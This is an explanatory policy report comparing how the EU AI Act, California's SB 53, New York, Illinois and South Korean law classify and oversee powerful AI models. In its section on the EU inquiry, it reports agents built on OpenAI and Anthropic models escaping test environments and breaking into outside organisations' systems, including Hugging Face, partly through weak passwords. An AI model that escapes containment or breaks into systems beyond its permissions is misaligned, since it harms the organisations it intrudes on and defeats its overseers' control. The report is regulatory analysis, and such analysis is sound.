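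The definition leaves out people who are affected by a model without using it. Suppose 300 recruiters use the Danish firm's tool to sort applications from 200,000 people. The model's reach through that tool is 300. Röttger and colleagues reasonably exclude indirect exposure because otherwise almost every internet user would count. But their measure would miss much of the harm when many employers rely on the same model and therefore reject the same applicants.

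It is unclear whether a model can be designated for its reach alone. Article 51(1)(b) refers to capabilities "or an impact", and Recital 111 treats a significant market impact due to reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities. But Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities. A designation based only on the number of users would therefore be easier to challenge than one that also relied on evidence of unusual capability.

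### ESM3, a protein model

None of the four benchmarks in the trial would work for ESM3, a family of protein models, because it can't take the questions as input. A user supplies part of a protein's chain of amino acids, its three-dimensional shape or its biological function, and the model predicts what is missing. Researchers can use it to design proteins that don't exist in nature. The smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, is free to download, while the larger ones, with 7 billion and 98 billion, are available only through a service with safety filters.

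In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue that the AI Act's strictest duties should apply to ESM3. They divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that the model could make four of them easier, including design and weaponisation. Their ratings are subjective and based on the model's documentation, not on experiments. They also cite researchers who think such tools are unlikely to add much to the real risk.

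To designate ESM3, the Commission must first establish that the model is general-purpose. Qureshi and colleagues go through the three conditions in Article 3(63). Other software can plainly build on ESM3's predictions, so it meets the integration condition. For generality, they rely on Recital 98, since even the smallest version has more than a billion parameters. For the range of tasks, they list generating new proteins, predicting protein shapes, finding a sequence that would fold into a given shape, identifying a protein's function, and improving a design step by step.

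The strongest counterargument is that all these tasks are about proteins, whereas Article 3(63) requires "significant generality" and "a wide range of distinct tasks". If dividing one subject into five tasks were enough, a chess program could qualify because it can choose openings, play endgames, solve puzzles, evaluate positions and analyse old games. "Significant" and "wide" would then exclude very little. Recital 98 is a serious reply, but a recital can only help to interpret a definition and can't replace it.

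The Commission's guidelines also weigh against classifying ESM3 as general-purpose. The model produces no human language, images or video, so it seems to fail the guidelines' numerical test, and the guidelines list models of physical systems as an example outside the category. Qureshi and colleagues accept that ESM3 probably isn't general-purpose under the current guidelines.

Their claim that even the smallest version passes the compute part of the test is doubtful. They give its training compute as 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP and its training data as 771 billion tokens, but the usual formula gives

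6 × 1.4 billion × 771 billion = 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP

The small model's training compute is about one-fifteenth of the 10^23 threshold. To reach the higher figure, the developers would have had to train it on the full dataset about 165 times. The figure probably belongs to the 98-billion-parameter version, which would need only two or three passes. If so, the version that anyone can download fails both parts of the test.

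If ESM3 were general-purpose, it would do well on some Annex XIII criteria and poorly on others. Even the largest version has far fewer parameters than Llama 3.1 405B, and its training compute is about a tenth of the threshold for the upper tier. Qureshi and colleagues do not report how many business users or end-users it has. The best argument for designation is point (d), which names biological sequences as a type of input or output and refers to the state of the art for each type. ESM3 was state of the art among protein models when its developers released it in 2024. Its ability to do several tasks without retraining also supports designation under point (e).

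Qureshi and colleagues see the mention of biological sequences as a sign that legislators had biological risks in mind. That is plausible, but it doesn't bring ESM3 into the category, because Annex XIII applies only to models that are already general-purpose. The example would still make sense for a broad model that could both write essays and design proteins.

They regard designation as the easiest short-term remedy, preferably followed by a revision of the guidelines. They also suggest amending Article 51 so that the Commission could designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general-purpose. An amendment would take much longer, but it is the only remedy that doesn't depend on stretching the definition of "general-purpose". None of these remedies would recall the copies of the small model that people have already downloaded.

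### The official list

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The list should cover all such models, including those above the compute threshold and those the Commission has designated. As of early December 2026, no official list or designation of any model has been confirmed.

The lack of designations is not very surprising, because the Commission has only recently begun to enforce the rules. It made its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October it was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). A request for information doesn't place a model in the upper tier.

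The lack of a published list is harder to explain, since dozens of models probably exceed 10^25 FLOP and their providers must notify the Commission. But Article 52(6) sets no deadline for publishing the first list, and providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

An official list of models with systemic risk would help firms that modify other companies' models. If the Danish firm doesn't know a model's training compute, it becomes a provider once its further training passes a threshold, which is 100 times higher for models with systemic risk than for other general-purpose models. Without a list, the firm has to ask the model's provider which threshold applies.

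## What classification requires of developers, and how it is enforced

Article 53 of the AI Act sets duties for providers of all general-purpose models, and Article 55 adds more for providers of models with systemic risk. Providers of open-source models without systemic risk have the fewest duties.

| Duty | Lower tier | Lower tier, open-source | Upper tier, open-source or not |
|---|---|---|---|
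| Technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for firms that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model evaluation | No | No | Yes |
| Assessing and reducing systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Reporting serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Security for the model and its hardware | No | No | Yes |

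The AI Office and national authorities can ask for the technical documentation. Firms that build on the model receive separate information. For example, a Danish firm needs to know if the model handles Danish badly before using it to sort job applications.

The summary of training content mainly helps copyright holders. The European Commission requires it to describe public and private datasets and to list the large publicly available ones. A newspaper could check the list for a dataset it knows contains its articles. Finding one would not prove that the provider broke the law, because EU copyright law allows text and data mining under certain conditions.

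### The open-source exemption

To qualify for the exemption, a provider must release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and share it. It must also publish the parameters and information about the model's architecture and use. Other firms can then examine the model, so they have less need for separate documentation. But they cannot get a list of the training data from the parameters, which is a good reason to still require the copyright policy and the training summary.

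The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, as Arab48 notes in reporting on the Commission's guidance. A provider can't recall parameters it has published, so an exemption from testing before release would make the least sense for the most capable open models.

### One model under the Code of Practice

Suppose the Canadian company plans a second model, trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and signs the Code of Practice to show that it meets its duties. Under the safety and security chapter, it must first write a Safety and Security Framework, which explains how it will assess systemic risks and decide whether they are acceptable. It must finish the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and then give the AI Office access to it.

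The framework has to state who is responsible for what. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from October, analyses this part of the Code and offers a checklist. The Code divides the work into four responsibilities:

- oversight, which might go to a committee of the board
- ownership, for the managers whose teams build and release the model
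- support and monitoring, for someone such as a chief risk officer
- assurance, for internal auditors who check the others' work

The company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. An auditor who can't run the model can do little more than read what the engineers wrote about it.

The framework also sets out risk tiers for each of the Code's four specified risks. The Canadian company might write these for cyber offence:

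| Tier | What the model can do | What the company will do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explain known security flaws | Monitor use |
| 2 | Find and exploit simple flaws without help | Filter requests, check some customers' identities and guard the parameters more closely |
| 3 | Carry out a complete attack on a well-defended network | Withhold the model until stronger safeguards exist |

The company then tests the model, normally with outside evaluators as well as its own staff. The Code requires a safety margin because testing may not reveal everything the model can do. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much testing can underestimate a model. If the results put the model near the top of tier 2, the company might therefore apply some of its tier 3 safeguards early.

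Next, the developer decides whether to proceed with developing, using or selling the model. If it considers any systemic risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards and assess the model again, or else delay or restrict the model.

If the company goes ahead, it sends the AI Office a Model Report with its test results, its safeguards and its reasons for accepting the remaining risk. It doesn't have to wait for approval before launch. After launch it monitors the model and updates the report. If something goes wrong, the Code sets deadlines for a first report to the authorities, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved:

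| Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The main weakness of this procedure is that the company measures itself against tiers it wrote. A competitor could put "exploit simple flaws" in its first tier and release a similar model with fewer safeguards. The AI Office can challenge either framework, but only if its staff have time to read both closely.

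### Who signed

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

A company that doesn't sign the code of practice has the same legal duties but must find another way to show that it meets them. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025) reports that the Commission offers signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it gets these benefits for safety but must prove separately that it complies with the rules on documentation and copyright.

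### What experts expected to work

Eight months before the Commission published the Code, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 experts on which safety measures would reduce systemic risk. The experts specialised in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. About 41 per cent worked in academia, 40 per cent in non-profit organisations and 8 per cent in industry.

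The researchers drew 37 possible measures from the literature and reduced them to 27 after a workshop. Experts rated how well each would work against four risks: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democracy, weapons of mass destruction, and harmful bias. The researchers then picked out eight measures that had strong agreement across all four risks and that experts often included in their ten preferred measures. Each range below runs from the risk with the least agreement to the one with the most.

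| Measure | Experts who agreed it would be effective |
|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 66–75% |
| Outside review of the company's testing methods | 63–83% |
| Independent audits of the model before release | 62–87% |
| Risk committees, internal audit and similar governance | 59–79% |
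| Limits set by a third party that halt development or release | 51–78% |
| Filtering dangerous requests and answers | 51–84% |

Much of this resembles the European rules. The clearest difference, in the seventh row, is that a third party would set the limits, whereas the Code lets each company set its own.

The survey shows what a group of specialists believed, which is useful when nobody has measured the effects directly, but it can't show that any of the measures work. Uuk and colleagues also told respondents to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that competent regulators supervised it. Those assumptions make the high ratings less surprising, and we can learn little from the answers about how a measure would work if a company did the minimum and the regulator was short of staff.

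Only about six of the 76 experts came from industry, where people know most about what the measures involve in practice. At least 91 per cent of respondents considered every measure technically feasible, but that doesn't mean companies could afford it. Three of the six authors worked at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules on AI. A gap of a few percentage points between two measures may reflect only two or three people's answers, so the exact ranking deserves little weight.

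### The AI Office's powers and staff

During the first year of the duties, the AI Office relied on what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues, in which providers shared information and officials suggested improvements. These continue, but since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to compel providers to comply. According to Mondaq, a website that publishes articles by law firms, the AI Office can request documents, evaluate the model if the documents are insufficient, and then order the provider to correct the problem. In a serious case it can restrict the model's availability in the EU. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) adds that it can have a model withdrawn or recalled.

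The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for providers with a turnover above €500 million, so one with €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million. The same maximum applies to a provider that ignores a request for information or gives a misleading answer, even if its model is safe.

According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), employees of AI companies can also report problems to the office through a secure whistleblower tool, and firms that build on a model can complain about its provider through a separate channel. If the Canadian company refused to explain its model's limits, the Danish firm could complain to the office without having to sue.

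The team that would examine the most capable models is small. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 people. A Commission official told Soares that the AI safety team had 38 of the AI Office's 145 staff, with another 34 in regulation and compliance. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* cites a reply to a member of the European Parliament that put the safety unit at over 40. The figures may differ only because of when and how staff were counted. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the office, subject to the EU's 2027 budget.

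Whether that is enough depends on how the office uses them. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, told Soares that it should concentrate on the few providers of the most capable models. The think tank Pour Demain wants at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

Outside evaluators could do some of the oversight. In January 2027 the AI Office will hold an online workshop on embedded evaluation, which the European Commission's *Call for participants* describes as giving independent experts employee-like access to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. An evaluator who is there for months could notice a dangerous experiment that a test of the finished model would miss. The workshop will discuss the unresolved questions of who is qualified,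 what the provider may keep secret and how to stop evaluators from growing too close to the company. It does not itself create a duty to admit evaluators. etailment reports that the Commission is also building secure test environments to examine advanced models itself.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office made its first requests by 26 August 2026, when Borak (2026) reported them in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, citing a Commission spokesman. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, gives the date as 24 August, which is consistent with that report. Mondaq's date of 29 August is too late, and may come from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, on the weekend of 29 and 30 August. The Commission confirmed the requests on 1 September, according to The Star's *EU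 questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

In October Virkkunen said that about ten of the requests went to companies with the most advanced models and concerned safety, while about 20 concerned copyright and training data (quoted in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*). Mondaq reports that the safety requests covered protection against theft and attack, external evaluations, and how providers monitor their models after release, and that the copyright requests went to companies that had neither published a training summary nor joined the informal dialogues.

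The Commission at first refused to name any recipients. On 9 October the news agency dpa reported in *KI-Angriffe* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among them.

Mätzler notes that the August letters were titled "Simple request for information". For general-purpose models, however, these requests are binding, and an inadequate answer can lead to a fine. A request doesn't imply wrongdoing, because an official might ask 30 companies for documents to find out which of them have done the required work.

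### The inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

Two of these companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, have since received closer attention. In July an agent running on two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during security tests. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) reports that a testing partner had mistakenly given Anthropic's models real internet access, and that they got in through weaknesses such as poor passwords.

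Both companies had volunteered documents about the incidents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient, according to a Euronews report that Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises. In October, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected European organisations and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. KultureGeek says the replies arrived on 24 November.

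In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Its sources were unnamed, and a Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the replies.

| Stage | What it means | OpenAI and Anthropic, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
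| Request for information | The Commission wants evidence | Done, and both have replied |
| Formal proceedings | The Commission is investigating a suspected breach | Reportedly planned |
| Finding of breach | The Commission has decided that a provider broke the rules | None |
| Fine or restriction | The provider must pay, or change or withdraw its model | None |

A formal case would test whether the AI Act covers the incidents, since they happened during testing. The companies could argue that the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before they reach the market. The Commission could answer that Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. Bloomberg's sources similarly suggest that the incidents could amount to a failure to assess risks during internal research.

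The Commission's case is stronger for a model that was already on the market. Stan identifies one of the two OpenAI models as Sol, the company's flagship. If OpenAI had placed Sol on the EU market before the attack, the research exception would not cover it, even though the attack took place during a test. The case is harder to make for an unreleased model, since Article 55 applies only to models that meet the definition. The Commission would probably have to argue that the provider's duties for its released models extend to the experiments it runs with their successors.

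By early December 2026, four months into enforcement, no provider of a general-purpose model had been fined under the AI Act. That is a short time by the Commission's standards. It has enforced the Digital Services Act against large platforms since April 2023 and has reached preliminary findings of breach in 20 cases, but it has fined only three companies, according to inSüdthüringen's *EU-Strafe droht*. Critics call that hesitant, while the Commission replies that its decisions have to survive in court and that it would rather secure improvements than collect fines. AI models change faster than most online platforms, so if a case against OpenAI or Anthropic took three years, the models involved would probably be long out of use when the Commission decided it.

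## Frontier models and catastrophic risk in American and Korean law

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on "frontier models", general models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The laws are meant to prevent "catastrophic risk", which they define by the number of casualties or the cost of the damage. South Korea uses the same compute threshold, which is ten times the EU's threshold for the upper tier. The Canadian company's planned second model, at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, would therefore face the AI Act's strictest duties but would not be a frontier model in any of the three states.

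### The revoked federal order

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 already used the 10^26 threshold. Developers of models above it had to tell the federal government about their training runs, security and safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins, the threshold was 10^23. These models need far less computation than a leading chatbot, but some might still help someone design a weapon.

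The lower threshold would have covered the largest version of the protein model ESM3, whether or not it counted as general-purpose, but not the small version that anyone can download. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and none of the three state laws has a separate threshold for biological models.

### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed its less strict successor, SB 53, in September 2025. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025).

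*California SB 53* (2025), AGORA's copy of the law, defines a "foundation model" as one that is trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A foundation model is a frontier model if its training, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, took more than 10^26 operations. A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts a training run in which it intends to use that much compute.

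The total also includes the computing power used to train the original version of any model that a developer modifies. If the Danish firm fine-tuned someone else's frontier model, the result could therefore count as a frontier model. The firm would probably not become a frontier developer, because a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, that much computing power.

SB 53 then defines a "large frontier developer" as one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

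| Rule | Other frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic information about each new model, such as its intended uses | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Yes | Yes |
| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Do not punish safety staff who report serious dangers | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk | No | Yes |
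| Publish summaries of risk assessments | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | No | Yes |
| Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

The last row is easy to overlook. A small frontier developer has real duties, but the law's civil penalties apply only to large ones.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

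- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

This definition gives a precise size for the harm but not a precise probability. "Foreseeable and material" could describe a one-in-a-hundred chance of disaster, and perhaps a one-in-ten-thousand chance. Large developers must describe their own thresholds for deciding when a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk.

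SB 53 is stricter than the AI Act on models that a company has not released. A large developer's framework must cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. A model used only for research before its release may fall outside the AI Act.

California has few ways to check what companies tell it. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's Attorney General. An earlier draft of the bill would have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the final law omits them.

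By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the compute and revenue thresholds in the state's definitions. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The law's text in AGORA gives the department no power to change the thresholds itself, whereas the European Commission can change the EU's thresholds by delegated act.

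### How New York and Illinois differ

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 but complained that it was not specific enough. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she signed amendments on 27 March 2026 to bring it closer to California's law. The original version applied to models that exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The amended version drops the cost threshold and uses California's revenue threshold to identify large developers.

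Illinois followed in July 2026. Governor JB Pritzker said that Congress and the president should have passed similar legislation but had been unwilling to, according to Capitol News Illinois.

The three laws define frontier models and catastrophic risk in the same way and differ mainly in their duties and dates. Those in the table come from SB 53, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

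| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main dates | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Registration from 1 January 2027; safety framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration of large developers | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Annual independent audit of large developers | No | No | Yes |
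| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum civil penalty for large developers | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. For other incidents, the 72-hour period in New York and Illinois starts once the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe one has happened, even if it is still investigating.

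New York's law covers models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. These limits exclude few leading companies. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out that the state laws reach any developer whose models users in one of the three states can access, wherever the company is based.

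When a large developer registers in New York, it must name its owners and three contact people and pay its share of the cost of running the scheme. The state must then publish a list of registered developers. Because the list doesn't name models, a firm checking the status of a particular model would find it less useful than the EU's missing list of models. A developer that fails to register faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million.

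The Illinois audit requirement is the largest difference. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes it as a significant step beyond the other two states. The auditor must have experience with specialists in the safety of frontier models, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays for the audit but cannot make payment depend on the result. The developer must also show the auditor unredacted documents and publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

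The audit checks whether the company has complied with the law and its own framework. It doesn't certify that a model is safe, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass. Still, an auditor who can read the unredacted documents is much more likely than a journalist to find a broken promise.

### Attempts to override the state laws

In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December, President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The order also withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws.

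The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) went further in July 2026 and asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules can implicitly override conflicting state AI laws, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to do this. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI also sued over Colorado's AI Act, which mainly concerned discrimination by AI systems, but the state replaced that law in May before any court ruled. By early December 2026, none of these efforts had overturned a state law on frontier models.

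A federal statute would be a more serious threat. In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers of models above 10^26 operations. It would require frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, according to Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, but it would also stop states from imposing new substantive duties on AI developers in much the same areas. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft that limited this restriction to three years. The Utah legislator Doug Fiefia objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

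In November Trahan proposed instead that federal law set a minimum and leave more protective state laws in force. Illinois's audit requirement might then survive if it was stricter than the federal one, though someone would have to decide how to compare them. The full text of the proposal is not yet public. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but Trump can still veto bills, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any federal law as uncertain.

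The states have also prepared for federal rules. California and New York may let developers meet their incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent federal scheme. Illinois lets an equivalent scheme satisfy the whole Act, but only if it includes comparable independent audits.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its Enforcement Decree, which contains the detailed rules, took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The Act imposes special duties for "high-impact AI" based on how people use it. CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, lists student assessment among the high-impact areas, much as the EU AI Act treats marking exams as a high-risk use.

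A separate category, "high-performance AI", covers systems whose training took at least 10^26 FLOP in total, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). Their operators may have to manage risks throughout the system's life and protect its users. Meeting this threshold may not be enough to qualify a system as high-performance AI. Chambers describes a draft of the decree under which a system also had to meet criteria in a public notice, and Baker Botts says that the draft notice added risk-based criteria.

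The two Korean categories can overlap. If a school used a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to mark exams, both sets of duties could apply. The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* makes this point but mistakenly gives the threshold as operations per second rather than total operations used in training.

The Korean threshold was meant to affect very few models. In September 2025 the science ministry believed that no model in the world had reached it, The Asia Business Daily reports. Epoch AI had already estimated that Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 were above 10^26. The ministry may have doubted these estimates or had its additional criteria in mind, but the disagreement shows how hard it is to apply a compute threshold when companies don't publish how much compute they used.

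*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), a report from the technology policy think tank ITIF, criticises compute thresholds as blunt and recommends oversight based on how AI performs. A performance test could exempt a large but harmless system, but the ministry would first need tests that everyone could apply consistently.

Mondaq reports that, under South Korea's draft decree, a foreign AI company would need a representative in the country if it had at least a million average daily users there, total revenue of 1 trillion won (about $750 million), or AI revenue of 10 billion won (about $7.5 million). These thresholds use company size to determine whether the government has a local contact, and don't measure how dangerous a model is.

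### Catastrophic risk and systemic risk compared

California's catastrophic risk differs from the AI Act's systemic risk in three main ways.

| | Catastrophic risk in SB 53 | Systemic risk in the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Does the definition count casualties or damage? | Yes, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage | No, it requires a "significant impact" |
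| Does it include gradual social harms? | No, the harm must come from a single incident | Yes, if they meet the other conditions |
| Who must prove what? | Compute settles whether a model is a frontier model, and the state must prove a violation in court | Compute creates a presumption, and the provider must show that its model is an exception |

California's numerical thresholds make its definition easier to apply after a disaster. If a model caused $900 million of property damage and nobody was hurt, the harm would fall below the $1 billion threshold. But before a disaster, a developer still has to predict whether the damage could exceed that amount, which may be no easier than predicting a significant impact on the EU market.

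The definition's list of harmful acts includes cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal used a model to attack a power company's network and personally directed each step, the risk of that attack wouldn't qualify, however much damage it could do. In Europe, the Code of Practice requires signatories to assess cyber offence whether or not a person directs the attack.

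California's law is stricter than the AI Act in one respect. It excludes information that is publicly available in a substantially similar form, but only if people can get it from a source other than a foundation model. A developer whose model helps with biological weapons therefore couldn't rely on this exclusion by pointing to an older model that gives the same help. Under the AI Act, the older model could be evidence that the risk isn't specific to the most advanced models.

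California's definition and the AI Act's differ most on gradual harms. A bias shared by many employers' recruitment tools would not kill or injure anyone in a single incident, so California's definition excludes it. The AI Act might include it if the bias counts as specific to high-impact capabilities. The same is true of a model that slowly distorts public debate.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how this narrow focus affects reporting. A cyberattack by an unsupervised agent is on California's list, but a "critical safety incident" usually involves death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Unless the agent did this, California's law did not require OpenAI to report the attack. The European Code sets a five-day deadline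 for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, even if nobody is hurt.

In California, a developer can't exempt a model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations by showing that it performs poorly, because the compute threshold is part of the definition of a frontier model. Nor can an official designate a model below the threshold as one. To obtain a penalty, the Attorney General must prove that a large developer broke a rule, for example by ignoring its own framework, but doesn't have to prove that the model was likely to cause a catastrophe. The Commission must also establish a breach before it fines anyone, but it can first demand documents and test the model.

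California shifts the burden of proof in whistleblower disputes. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, for example, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

The policy analyst Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan propose a different trigger in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They would apply the main duties to frontier companies instead of individual models. A company might be covered if it spends more than a set amount on AI research and development each year, such as $1 billion.

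Supporters of regulating whole companies above a spending threshold argue that training compute is becoming a worse guide to capability as developers rely more on reasoning after training. They add that many dangers depend on how a company behaves, including how well it protects its research and what it lets its models do internally. A spending threshold would also exempt universities and small firms without anyone having to measure their models. Financial regulators already supervise banks and insurers as whole companies, as well as the individual products they sell.

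SB 53's revenue threshold applies to the company, as do its rules on internal governance, security and whistleblowers. But the law covers only companies that train a frontier model, so a firm could spend billions of dollars on AI and avoid the law by keeping each model below 10^26 operations.

An obvious objection is that a small company can build a dangerous model. It might copy a leading model's abilities through distillation or specialise in biology, where even a dangerous model may be cheap to train. If someone used the model to design a virus, the company's small customer base would not make the virus less deadly.

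Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the most dangerous general abilities are likely to appear first at the companies that spend the most. A government that supervised those companies could learn about a new danger before smaller companies reproduced it, and then add rules for particular models if necessary. California's legislators reasoned similarly, stating in SB 53 that smaller companies, or those behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that the state may then need more legislation.

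The reply is convincing for expensive general models, but it depends on legislators acting quickly. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a model that costs $900 million to train would cost about $100 million to match two years later. New York and California each took more than a year to go from a first frontier bill to a law in force. The reply is weakest for biology, because a specialised developer might discover a dangerous ability before the large companies do. Supervising the large companies seems sensible, but it would work better if regulators also had the power to regulate an unusually dangerous model from a smaller company.

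### Three models under three laws

Suppose three developers each offer a general language model in the EU, California and South Korea. The start-up in the second row has no large affiliates, and the Commission has not designated any of the models.

| Invented model | European Union | California | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^25 FLOP, from a large company | Presumed to belong in the upper tier | Not a frontier model | Below the threshold |
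| 2 × 10^26 FLOP, from a start-up with little revenue | Presumed to belong in the upper tier | Frontier model with the basic duties only | Above the compute threshold, but may have to meet other criteria |
| 8 × 10^24 FLOP, with capabilities at the frontier | No presumption, but the Commission can designate it | Not a frontier model | Below the threshold |

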